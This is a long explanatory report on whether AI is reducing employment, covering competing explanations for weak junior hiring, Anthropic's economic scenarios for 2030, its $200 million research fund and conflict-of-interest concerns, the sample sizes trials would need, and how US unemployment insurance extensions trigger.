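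The timing makes it harder to tell these causes apart. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations but that the decline began before ChatGPT. They think higher interest rates fit the timing better. McCrory makes a similar point in his July 2026 essay, which The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn’t Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026) quotes at length. He argues that hiring is a form of investment, so firms do less of it when the future is uncertain, and that since 2022 the United States has had its largest labor market slowdown outside a recession.

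Remote work is another possible explanation. It is common in many of the occupations that AI affects most, and employers may be less willing to train a beginner they rarely meet. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain the drop in junior hiring in exposed jobs, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between graduates' unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work in an occupation.

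Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the pattern they found remains when they control for interest rates and remote work, and when they leave out the technology industry. It is also hard to see why interest rates would hurt young workers mainly in jobs where people use AI for automation. But those jobs include programming and customer service, where firms may have over-hired during the pandemic.

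Companies' own explanations for layoffs are poor evidence of whether AI caused them. Brookings points out that chief executives may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to admit they hired too many people.

The most useful data would show when each firm started using AI, for which tasks, and whom it hired before and after. Researchers could then compare bookkeepers at firms that adopted AI with those at firms that didn't, in the same months and at the same interest rates. Two studies that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes have tried versions of this, with different results. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used US résumés and job postings and found that junior employment dropped sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to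 whether the employer encouraged the use of AI.

Neither result is decisive. A firm in financial trouble might adopt AI and stop hiring for the same reason, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. A firm that doesn't use AI might lose clients to one that does, and comparing their hiring would then understate the harm. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also different from handing their tasks to it. A stronger study would randomly choose which firms or offices get an AI tool first and track their hiring.

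Researchers also need records that follow young people who don't get these jobs, to learn whether they end up in comparable work. If young bookkeepers and programmers were still falling behind after a long period of lower interest rates, when hiring had recovered elsewhere, interest rates would be a much weaker explanation. The reporting requirements Anthropic proposes in its framework would help with the data on firms, provided that independent researchers could link that data to payroll records.

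### Where McCrory and Amodei disagree

McCrory's essay brings together 18 months of Anthropic's economic research, though he presents the views as his own. He reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, that there was roughly one job opening for each unemployed person, and that the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work was close to its highest level in decades. An update of the March study with newer data again showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

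He also argues that AI use is now widespread enough for an effect to be visible. About 20% of firms use it, rising to 40% in the information sector. Labor productivity grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6% before the pandemic, and grew faster in sectors that use more AI, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026).

McCrory's explanation is that AI has so far made skilled people more productive instead of replacing them. People who know more about a subject succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. After six months, users are more likely to treat it as a thought partner. But this evidence comes from people who use Claude, so it would miss a bookkeeper whose firm replaced her with software. Even if McCrory is right about the average worker, young people starting out could still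 be worse off, because firms have less reason to hire beginners if AI makes experienced people more valuable and does the simple tasks itself.

Amodei and McCrory agree about AI's effect on jobs so far. Amodei wrote in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. McCrory accepts that hiring has weakened for young people in jobs exposed to AI, but he is "unconvinced" that AI is the cause.

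McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts come closest to conflicting over the year to July 2027, when McCrory expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI. Amodei's 2025 forecast of 10–20% unemployment runs until May 2030, so they could both be right if unemployment reached that level between those dates.

The deeper disagreement is about whether AI companies will close the remaining gaps in what AI can do, as Amodei expects. McCrory thinks these gaps keep human expertise valuable, but he accepts that better models may close them and that AI could eventually automate innovation.

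Lichtenberg argues that McCrory's data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original forecast, because unemployment in exposed occupations should already have begun to diverge. This objection would be strong if Amodei had predicted a steady rise starting in 2025, but it is weaker against a forecast of sudden change. McCrory has since helped build a model in which very different futures look almost the same until the end of 2027.

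### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 McCrory and four co-authors, led by the economist Anton Korinek, published that model. They divide the workforce into two groups. About 62% of workers are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which AI can affect directly. The rest are in occupations that AI doesn't directly affect in the model, such as construction. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some of the people who did them must find work in the second group, and unemployment rises if they lose their jobs faster than that group can absorb them.

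The authors assign no probabilities to their three scenarios. The first four rows below are assumptions about 2030, and the rest are results.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| Share of AI use that automates the task | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
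| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The authors also assume that changing occupations gets harder as AI spreads. In the extreme scenario, a cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work is about a quarter as effective as in normal times.

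Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range of 10–20% unemployment, and it reaches only the lower end of that range. To get there, AI would have to do almost half of today's cognitive work within about three years and create no new tasks for people. But all three scenarios start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. The authors conclude that today's data can't rule out any of them. McCrory told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

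The most disruptive scenario that Anthropic's economists modeled might not qualify for Tier 3 of the company's framework. Unemployment in that scenario is 11.9%, close to the 10% of Tier 2 and below the nearly 15% of April 2020. This result depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. The economists assume that cognitive wages adjust fairly slowly. When they let wages adjust at once, unemployment in the same scenario is only 3.1%, but cognitive workers earn 42% less than they would without AI, a loss that the framework's trigger would not capture.

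The extreme scenario partly supports Amodei's claim that fast growth would make redistribution affordable. The economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose, and a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up their losses. But in another case, AI raises productivity only as much as in the substantial scenario but displaces workers as severely as in the extreme one, while the supply of capital responds slowly. GDP then rises by 7.2%, and protecting cognitive workers' incomes would take 84% of the gain.

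Economists have criticized the model. Some who read a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, and some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Ben Moll, one of those readers, has since written an essay with Alex Imas that dismisses predictions of double-digit growth within a decade, Nolan reports. Moll argues that such growth would require AI to spread through the economy faster than automation ever has, and people to keep spending more on whatever AI makes cheap.

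Other omissions make the model too optimistic about jobs. It leaves out the drop in spending when people lose their income, which could cost more people their jobs. It also assumes no rapid progress in robotics before 2030. In the extreme scenario, millions of former office workers find jobs in physical occupations, at wages a third higher than they would be without AI. If robots could do much of that work too, there would be fewer jobs for these workers to move to.

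## How the $200 million research fund works

The research fund is meant to pay for studies of what would help, whereas most studies of AI and jobs have been attempts to measure harm. When Anthropic announced the fund in June, it gave "scant details" beyond a promise of research trials and program evaluation (Fortune, 2026). It gave more details in its research agenda on 22 July.

Anthropic expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million. It may give more to a well-planned project with a large potential impact, but it won't make grants below $1 million. Applicants can be universities, research institutes, policy research organizations, or nonprofits that have run large field experiments. A professor may lead a project, but their university has to submit the proposal. The fund is global, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of research ideas leans toward the United States.

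Anthropic also wants recipients to publish interim findings at key milestones. It argues that AI could change society faster than the usual cycle of grants and journal articles, so early findings may be more useful than final results that arrive late.

### The five priorities

| Priority | Studies that Anthropic suggests |
|---|---|
| AI in the workplace | Experiments that assign AI systems, or ways of introducing them, to firms or teams by chance; evaluations of retention tax credits |
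| Moving between jobs | Training, job placement and easier licensing; apprenticeships in fields where AI does the beginners' tasks; paid leave for retraining; new school and college curricula |
| Income support | Changes to unemployment insurance; payments to people who have used up their benefits or never qualified; long cash pilots at "livable levels" |
| Worker stakes in AI-driven growth | Capital accounts; dividends for people who live near AI data centers; comparisons of taxes on profits, capital gains and computing |
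| Public investment | Paid work in teaching, community health and parks; guaranteed jobs for displaced workers; AI-based legal, medical and financial help for people who lack it |

Many of these ideas come from the framework, and Anthropic says it will consider ambitious proposals outside the list.

The workplace experiments would fill a gap, because researchers have mostly watched for short periods what firms choose to do with AI. Suppose 200 accounting firms agree to adopt the same software. In half of them, chosen by lottery, the bookkeepers help plan how to use it in their work, and in the other half the managers decide alone. Researchers could then see whether the first group keeps more of its bookkeepers, trains its juniors better or shares more of the gains with staff.

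Anthropic wants researchers to use the cash pilots to track work and spending, but also family stability, child development, civic participation and how people use their time. This part of the agenda relates most closely to Amodei's worry that money alone won't give people a purpose.

A research team with enough money can run some of these studies by itself, such as those that give people cash, train them or open investment accounts for them. But it can't change a state's rules for unemployment insurance or license a nurse. For that it needs a willing state government, or it has to wait until a state changes its rules and study what happens. The team could imitate a retention tax credit by paying firms the same amount, but a firm may treat a two-year payment from a university differently from a permanent law. Taxes on AI are the hardest to test because a national tax applies to every company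 at once, leaving no untaxed companies for comparison.

### From small grants to large ones

The fund grew out of the Economic Futures Program, which Anthropic (2025) launched to offer rapid research grants of $10,000 to $50,000. Recipients would also get $5,000 in credits for using Claude in their analysis, and Anthropic asked them to present their findings within six months. Anthropic aimed the program at economists and PhD students who could work quickly with existing data. The program also included meetings in Washington and London, where authors would present two- or three-page policy proposals that a government could adopt within 18 months. It no longer accepts applications for research grants.

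Anthropic says it made the change because it thinks it can have the most impact with large projects, and because it found many small grants hard to manage at once. The second reason is about Anthropic's staffing, not the value of small studies. Much of the evidence on young workers in exposed occupations came from a few economists with access to good payroll data, and work like that can cost far less than $1 million. The Sloan Foundation (2026), a private funder of science, has supported a project too small for Anthropic's fund to consider. It gave Harvard $391,680 for an economics project on how science should allocate money and credit as the use of AI grows.

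Some small studies may still get funding through intermediaries, since Anthropic is interested in partners who could run a program of small pilots and scale up the ones that work. Otherwise the money will go to the few organizations that can manage a field experiment costing $5 million or more.

As of 5 December 2026, Anthropic had not publicly announced a grant, a pilot or a recipient. In late November the fund's page, *Economic Futures*, described the five priorities and listed no awards. A delay of four and a half months isn't alarming for grants this large. But Anthropic had planned to make the first awards under its 2025 program within about seven weeks of launch, so the move to bigger projects has already slowed the process somewhat.

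### What the money buys

The fund would pay for 40 projects at $5 million each, or six at $30 million each with $20 million left over. Whether that is a lot depends on how many people a trial needs, which depends mostly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect.

Suppose 50% of displaced workers normally find a job within a year, and a training course would raise that to 53%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that exists. The number of people they need in each group is:

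n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who find work without the course and p₂ is the share who find work with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.50 and 0.53, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4991 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,350 people in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large requires about four times as many people.

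If the course costs $5,000 a person, training one group would cost about $22 million. A large grant could cover that, but real courses tend to cost more. In August 2026 Anthropic published a review of 56 randomized US studies of job training, by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff. They put the average cost at about $13,000 a person and the average gain in employment at two to three percentage points for each person offered a place. At $13,000 a person, training the same group would cost about $57 million, not including the researchers' pay.

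| What the trial tests | People in the program | Cost of the program alone | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 course, 3-point gain | 4,350 | $22 million | 11% |
| $13,000 course, 3-point gain | 4,350 | $57 million | 28% |
| $13,000 course, 2-point gain | 9,800 | $127 million | 64% |
| $13,000 course, 10-point gain | 385 | $5 million | 2.5% |
| $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 | $36 million | 18% |
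| $2,000 a month for three years | 1,000 | $72 million | 36% |

So a grant of the usual size can't pay for a conventional trial of an average training course. Researchers can save money by making the comparison group bigger than the training group, because its members cost little if researchers can use the state's wage records to see who has found work. With three people in the comparison group for every trainee, about 2,900 trainees would be enough to detect a three-point gain, though training them would still cost $38 million. Researchers can save the most by studying a program that a government already pays for and spending the grant only on the lottery and the follow-up.

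Without such savings, the fund is better suited to programs that might have large effects. Testing a course that raised employment by ten points would take fewer than 400 trainees. The well-known trial of Year Up, a year-long training program for disadvantaged young adults, had 2,544 participants at eight sites, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up’s Original Model* (2026). By the same formula, a trial of that size could reliably detect a change from 50% employment only if the change was at least 5.5 points. Anthropic's preference for bold pilots therefore makes some sense, but a fund that looks for big effects might never find a cheap policy that helps one person in fifty, even though such a policy could be well worth having for a whole country.

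A trial that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month in cash for three years would cost $36 million in payments alone, which is above the usual range. Anthropic asks for payments at livable levels, and few Americans could live on $12,000 a year. Doubling the payment would raise the cost to $72 million, more than a third of the fund. With another 1,000 people as a comparison group, the trial could detect a change in employment of about six percentage points but would probably miss a smaller one.

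Experiments that randomly assign whole firms, rather than individual workers, need even more people. Two bookkeepers at the same firm share a boss, a set of clients and perhaps a round of layoffs, so the second adds less information than a bookkeeper from another firm would. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of workers per firm and r measures how alike their outcomes are. With 50 workers per firm and a modest r of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 15,000 people across 300 firms instead of 4,350 people. Providing software costs less than providing training, but it is hard to get 600 firms to agree to have their use of AI assigned at random.

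### A company that pays for research on its own product

Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public when it pledged the money. It filed publicly on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. When the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion before costs. Early news reports gave a figure of $81.3 billion, which excluded the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

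The fund is small compared with these sums. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, so $200 million is a little more than one day's revenue. But it is an enormous amount for economists who usually apply for a few hundred thousand dollars. That difference is a large part of the problem, because Anthropic can change what a field studies at little cost to itself.

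The share sale gave Anthropic public shareholders, and some of the policies it wants researchers to study would cost them money. Still, the timing doesn't show that Anthropic made the pledge to please investors. It had started the smaller program a year earlier, and a company that wanted only to sell shares might have preferred not to bring up mass unemployment.

Anthropic has more at stake in some research questions than in others. Its sales hardly depend on whether cash improves the health of displaced workers' children. But it matters a great deal to Anthropic whether a tax on AI use would fall on AI companies or on their customers, and whether firms that adopt Claude end up with fewer employees. A pilot of AI-based legal aid could bring it new business if the pilot used Claude. Readers therefore have more reason to trust a study the fund pays for if it is about cash payments than if it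 is about token taxes.

Anthropic's research agenda omits most of the terms that determine whether research is independent. It doesn't cover whether Anthropic may see or delay a paper before publication, who chooses the grants, or whether outside experts review the proposals. It also doesn't cover access to Anthropic's own data, which could matter for the workplace experiments and for any study of how customers react to a tax. Funders often put such terms in the request for proposals or the grant contract, so recipients may still be protected, but the public can't judge that protection until Anthropic or a recipient publishes the terms. The agenda's one commitment about publication, early sharing at milestones, favors openness.

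OpenAI has given more detail about a similar program, and its terms show what might worry researchers. Two days before Anthropic's pledge, OpenAI (2026) invited economists to study data on how people use its products. Each project gets a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant. Researchers design and analyze their studies independently, but they work with the data under a nondisclosure agreement, share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path." OpenAI says this is to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context." The first three are reasonable when a company shares sensitive data, but "appropriate context" could cover almost any objection to an unwelcome result.

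Most of the studies Anthropic proposes wouldn't need its data. A trial of wage insurance, for example, can use government wage records, so Anthropic has less reason to review the paper and less power over researchers who refuse a review. Its influence would come mainly from deciding who gets the money.

### What critics fear and how Anthropic answers

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, uses the subtitle of her essay *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026) to note that Anthropic is offering $200 million to the "funding-starved social sciences" and to ask "at what cost?" Other critics have written about related concerns with the company or with industry money in general. *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, calls for more openness about conflicts of interest from industry funding and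 more research independent of industry. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026), an opinion piece from four months before the pledge, asks whether the two align too neatly. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

Industry money can distort a field even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose the fund pays for ten honest trials of worker training and none of a tax on AI use. Five years later, lawmakers who want to follow the evidence will have plenty on training and almost none on the tax, so the tax will look reckless. Researchers may also avoid questions that could annoy a funder they hope to approach again. Such distortion would be hard to spot from outside because each published paper could be sound.

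Anthropic's agenda includes taxes on AI, which is some evidence against the worry. The worry will be easier to assess once a list of grants is available.

Anthropic's answer rests partly on its status as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must "balance the financial interests of shareholders with the benefit to the broader public," according to its *Public Benefit Report*. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in an interview before the company submitted its draft papers for the share sale that it might make choices that conflict with its purely commercial interests and would be "really open about that", according to Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*. She, her brother Dario and the other five co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

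McCrory told the Harvard forum that he wants to use economics to help Anthropic understand the trade-offs between public benefit and commercial gain in its own decisions, The Harvard Crimson reports. He also said the research is meant to help society make choices that Anthropic shouldn't make on its own.

These are statements of intent, and the company's record is better evidence. Roodman and Massenkoff concluded that existing retraining programs would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale, although Anthropic recommends training grants in its framework. McCrory published data that don't fit well with his chief executive's warnings. Anthropic evidently lets its economists reach conclusions that don't suit its message. But neither result threatened its revenue, and both had an Anthropic economist as an author. It would be a harder test if a grant recipient found that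 firms using Claude dismissed more people than similar firms that didn't use it.

Anthropic's economics team says on its *Economics* page that it works to "publish and fund research". This dual role also creates a conflict of interest unrelated to shareholders. If the same people choose the grants, an economist who wants to show that the team's exposure measure is wrong would have to ask the team for money.

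Ordinary safeguards would deal with most of this. The contract could let researchers publish without Anthropic's approval, after a short period for the company to check for private data. Researchers could register their methods and main outcomes before the trial starts, so that neither they nor the funder could later choose the most flattering result. If a study needs data from Anthropic, an outside body could hold the data and give the same access to people who want to check the findings.

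Those measures protect a study once it has a grant, but they don't affect which studies get one. To give up control over that choice, Anthropic would need to let a panel of outside experts make it, or transfer the money irrevocably to an independent foundation. It could at least do so for research on AI taxes and on job losses at firms that use Claude, where it has the most to lose. It could also publish every grant with its terms, starting with the first award, at little cost.

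Researchers can also apply elsewhere for funding, which limits the power of any one company. RAISE US, a nonpartisan organization that works on the AI transition, has raised more than $500 million, Workshift reports. OpenAI's foundation plans to spend $1 billion this year, some of it on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and Google has also started funding work on the subject, according to another Workshift article. But economists who turn from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google would still rely on an AI company for funding.

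### Whether the results can arrive in time

Good trials take a long time. In its framework, Anthropic cites a large evaluation of federal services for job seekers that the research firm Mathematica dates to 2008–17, a period when the United States went through a deep recession and a full recovery. But Anthropic bases its policy proposals only on AI capabilities that exist now or that it expects within about a year.

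A new trial could be faster than that, but it could still take about three years. Suppose a university receives a grant in January 2027, spends six months hiring staff and signing up training providers, and then takes a year to enroll several thousand people. The average course in the retraining review lasts six months. If the researchers then follow everyone for a year, they will have complete data in January 2030. A three-year cash pilot with the same grant date, setup time and enrollment period would finish in mid-2031. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment runs only until May 2030, and Anthropic's economic scenarios differ mostly after 2027.

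Sharing early results helps, but they can mislead. Six months into a job-training trial, the trainees have only just finished the course while the comparison group has been looking for work the whole time, so a good course can look like a failure. Checking often also increases the risk of a false positive. A team that tests for an effect at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% significance threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of finding one when the program does nothing. Researchers can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for the early checks, but then those checks will detect only large effects.

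Some of the studies could finish quickly. A firm that gives an AI tool to randomly chosen teams may see changes in output and hiring within months, and economists can evaluate past policies with existing records. Slower trials may also be worth running, because if the demand for labor falls permanently, governments will still need to know in 2031 how people live on a basic income. Long trials are least useful for a sharp, temporary shock, which could be over before the results are ready.

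One of Anthropic's responses to the problem is a "fire drill", in which it would choose a few promising programs and expand them very quickly for job seekers in one state, before any emergency. In their review, Roodman and Massenkoff similarly recommend rapidly expanding one leading program for a specific group of workers and carefully measuring the results.

A normal trial shows whether a program works when an experienced organization runs it for a few hundred or a few thousand people, but not whether a state could offer it to 50,000 people within a year. The training programs with the best results rely on close ties to employers, which can take years to build, and attempts to copy them have often failed. By running a drill in a normal year, the state would find out before a crisis how quickly it could hire instructors, whether quality fell, how long people waited for help and whether the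 enrollment system could cope.

A drill could also measure whether trainees simply take jobs from other people, which small trials miss. The researchers could divide the state into local job markets and assign each by lottery to a large expansion of the program, a small one or none. If trainees did well but other job seekers did worse where the expansion was largest, the program would be mostly reshuffling jobs. This design needs many separate areas, just as experiments with firms need many firms.

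The fund couldn't pay for this alone. At $13,000 per person, the entire $200 million would train about 15,000 people. A $30 million grant would train about 2,300, which might be a useful exercise in one city but would put little strain on a state. So a realistic drill needs a governor or legislature willing to pay for most of the training, with Anthropic's money paying for the measurement.

Even a well-run trial of a training program would leave out the hardest part of a real jobs emergency, when people might finish a course and find no openings. Researchers could get closer to those conditions by including areas where a large employer has recently closed, since many people there are looking for work at once and few firms are hiring.

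## Insurance for people who lose their jobs

Anthropic wants to expand unemployment insurance, which pays people while they look for work, and wage insurance, which pays them after they take a lower-paid job. The United States has had unemployment insurance since the 1930s, and millions of people rely on it in a recession. The country has tried wage insurance only on a small scale, for older workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade.

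### How unemployment insurance pays

Every state runs its own program, and so do Washington, D.C., and two territories, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, which makes 53 in all. Within broad federal limits, each program decides who qualifies, how much they get and for how long. Most replace about half of a person's average weekly wage up to a maximum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2019), a guide from the office that does research for Congress. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but 16 now stop earlier, as CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* shows. (CBPP is the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute in Washington.)

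Benefits vary widely between states. The bookkeeper on $60,000 a year earned $1,154 a week, so half her wage is $577. Massachusetts had a weekly maximum of $795 in 2019 and now pays for up to 30 weeks, so she could receive about $17,300 there. Florida had a maximum of $275 and now pays for up to 12 weeks, so she would get $3,300, or about three weeks of her old pay.

Employers fund the system through payroll taxes. The federal tax is normally 0.6% of the first $7,000 a worker earns in a year, or $42. State taxes are higher, and a firm's rate goes up when its former employees claim more benefits.

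Self-employed people and people without enough recent earnings generally can't claim unemployment insurance. A freelance bookkeeper whose clients switch to software gets nothing, and neither does a graduate who can't find a first job. This gap is serious because the strongest signs of trouble so far concern people in their early twenties whom firms have not hired.

### How extensions switch on

Congress created the Extended Benefits program in 1970 to give people more weeks of unemployment benefits when jobs are scarce. The federal government and the states split the cost. A state starts paying the extra benefits when one of two unemployment rates gets high enough.

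The total rate is the ordinary unemployment rate. The insured rate is the number of people claiming regular unemployment benefits as a share of the jobs the system covers. It is usually lower than the total rate because many unemployed people can't or don't claim benefits.

| Trigger | Level | Look-back test | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, every state | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the past two years | Up to 13 |
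| Insured rate, optional | 6% | None | Up to 13 |
| Total rate, optional | 6.5% | At least 110% of the same months in either of the past two years | Up to 13 |
| Total rate, optional | 8% | Same as above | Up to 20 |

States with short regular benefits also get short extensions. The usual limit is half the regular weeks, so Florida's 12 weeks would become 18.

The program can start late because it uses averages over about three months. A state that qualifies through the total unemployment rate must also wait until the third week after it qualifies. When a state's extension ends, everyone on it loses the money at once, however many weeks they had left.

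It is also uneven, because each state chooses whether to adopt the optional triggers. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) shows that on 8 November 2020 Arizona was paying extended benefits with a total unemployment rate of 7.8%, while Arkansas, at 7.3%, was not. Arkansas was above the 6.5% level and easily passed the look-back test, but it had not adopted the trigger that uses the total rate. Its insured rate was only 3.3%, while Arizona's was exactly 6%.

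### Why extensions end while people are still out of work

The insured rate leaves out anyone who has moved from regular benefits to an extension. For example, a state with a million covered jobs and 60,000 people on regular benefits has an insured rate of 6%. If 20,000 of them use up their regular weeks over the next six months and move to Extended Benefits, and nobody new loses a job, the rate falls to 4%. The extension then ends for all 20,000, even though none of them has found work.

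This happened on a large scale during the pandemic. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to a 1980 change in the law. In Minnesota, the official insured unemployment rate fell to 4.8% in late 2020, just below the 5% trigger, and 25,302 people lost their extended benefits. The rate would have been 7.4% and rising if it had included people on extensions. Across 33 states and territories, more than 300,000 people were receiving extended benefits when the program switched off in this way. Many could soon move to a temporary federal program, but only because Congress had renewed it.

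The look-back test creates a separate problem, for example in a state with the optional total-rate trigger where unemployment jumps from 4% to 10% and stays there.

| Year after the jump | Unemployment | One year earlier | Two years earlier | Higher of the two ratios | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 4% | 4% | 250% | Up to 20 weeks |
| Second | 10% | 10% | 4% | 250% | Up to 20 weeks |
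| Third | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% | None |

In the third year, unemployment would have to reach 11% to keep the extension going. The trigger that applies in every state would also stop working then, because it requires the insured unemployment rate to be at least 120% of its average over the previous two years, and a rate that stays level can't meet that requirement. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let states look back three years instead of two to address this problem, but that option expired at the end of 2013.

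A slow rise can fail the test too. If unemployment climbs from 6.2% to 6.8% over two years, the ratio is just under 110%, and a state relying on the total rate pays nothing extra.

Bell and colleagues cite researchers who think the look-back arose mainly because seasonally adjusting each state's weekly claims was costly, and comparing the same weeks in different years makes that unnecessary. The look-back makes the program respond to rising unemployment. Lasting displacement could instead keep unemployment high but steady, which the formula would count as a return to normal.

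The optional 6% trigger has no look-back, and 37 states had it in April 2021. But it relies on the insured unemployment rate, which falls as people stay out of work longer. However well a trigger works, it adds at most 20 weeks to the usual 26, so a person who needs two years to find a job would spend more than half that time without benefits.

Congress has usually filled the gap with emergency programs. The one that began in 2008 paid out $72.1 billion in the 2010 fiscal year, while Extended Benefits paid out $8 billion, partly because people generally used their emergency weeks first. But emergency programs depend on votes in Congress, and that one lapsed five times. When another lapsed for a few days in December 2020, about 185,000 Californians had to wait until March to claim again because the state needed that long to update its systems.

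### Whether longer benefits discourage people from working

The usual objection to longer unemployment benefits is that people will take longer to find a job. This is hard to test because the law extends benefits in states with high unemployment, so longer benefits and high unemployment would occur together even if benefits had no effect on job search.

Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019), in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, found a way around this. Officials decide on extensions using early estimates of unemployment, which they later revise. Two states might both turn out to have had 6.4% unemployment, but if the early estimate for one was 6.6%, its residents could get 13 extra weeks of benefits by mistake. Since the mistake has nothing to do with the state's economy, any later difference in unemployment is probably due to the benefits. The economists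 found little difference, and estimate that the extensions after 2008, which took the maximum from 26 weeks to 99, added at most 0.3 percentage points to an unemployment rate that peaked at 10%.

Someone who gets more weeks of benefits may well search less hard for work. But if jobs are scarce, somebody else takes the job she passes up, and the money she spends helps keep other people employed. Equitable Growth's *Unemployment insurance might increase unemployment, but only slightly* acknowledges that some studies of whole economies have nevertheless found large effects on unemployment. The data-revision study separates cause from effect better than most, but it relies on statistical errors, which tend to be small and brief. People might behave differently if they knew that long benefits were permanent.

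Anthropic cites a 2021 paper on the pandemic by Peter Ganong and co-authors as evidence for paying benefits for longer, though they mainly studied larger benefits rather than longer ones. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits from April to July 2020 and $300 a week from the start of 2021. The researchers used JPMorgan Chase bank records to compare how often people found jobs before and after each change. They also compared workers for whom the flat sum was a large share of their old pay with those for whom it was a small share. In a later version of the paper, they reported that job search responded about a tenth as much as standard models predicted, even though the $600 gave most recipients more than they had earned at work.

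This is strong evidence that generous benefits don't always cause large drops in employment. It is weaker evidence about benefits that last a long time, because the supplements were temporary, many people expected their employers to call them back, and the virus kept others at home.

Both studies also cover crises that ended. If AI permanently cut the number of bookkeeping jobs while hospitals needed staff, two years of benefits might lead a bookkeeper to wait for work that wasn't coming back. Waiting would do little harm if there were too few jobs everywhere, because searching harder wouldn't create more.

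### What Anthropic would change

Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states, but it doesn't specify a new trigger level or a number of weeks. "Uniform" could mean several things. For example, if every state used the same trigger but kept its own benefit rules, the bookkeeper would get 13 more weeks in Massachusetts and six in Florida.

The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* report found that triggers based on the total unemployment rate reach many more people who have run out of regular benefits than triggers based on the insured unemployment rate. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would add weeks of benefits in steps as unemployment rises. Each step would end only when unemployment had fallen and a larger share of people in their prime working years had jobs. The employment requirement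 is an improvement for lasting displacement, since benefits wouldn't end just because people had given up looking for work.

A trigger is of little use if a state's systems can't deliver the payments. Anthropic points out that during the pandemic, old state systems couldn't handle the number of claims and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Congress chose a flat $600 supplement partly because many states couldn't have calculated a different amount for each person. Anthropic wants systems that can change benefits quickly and check identities across state lines in real time. Of its proposals on unemployment insurance, this one depends least on how AI turns out, and it would be useful in an ordinary recession.

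Anthropic proposes monthly payments to cover food, housing and healthcare for people whose unemployment benefits have run out. The payments would start once disruption reaches the level of a deep recession. Graduates and others looking for a first job could also qualify after documenting a period of job searching. Ganong and Pascal Noel, whose work Anthropic cites, found that household spending drops by about 12% when unemployment benefits end, even though people know the date in advance, which suggests that many households can't save enough to prepare.

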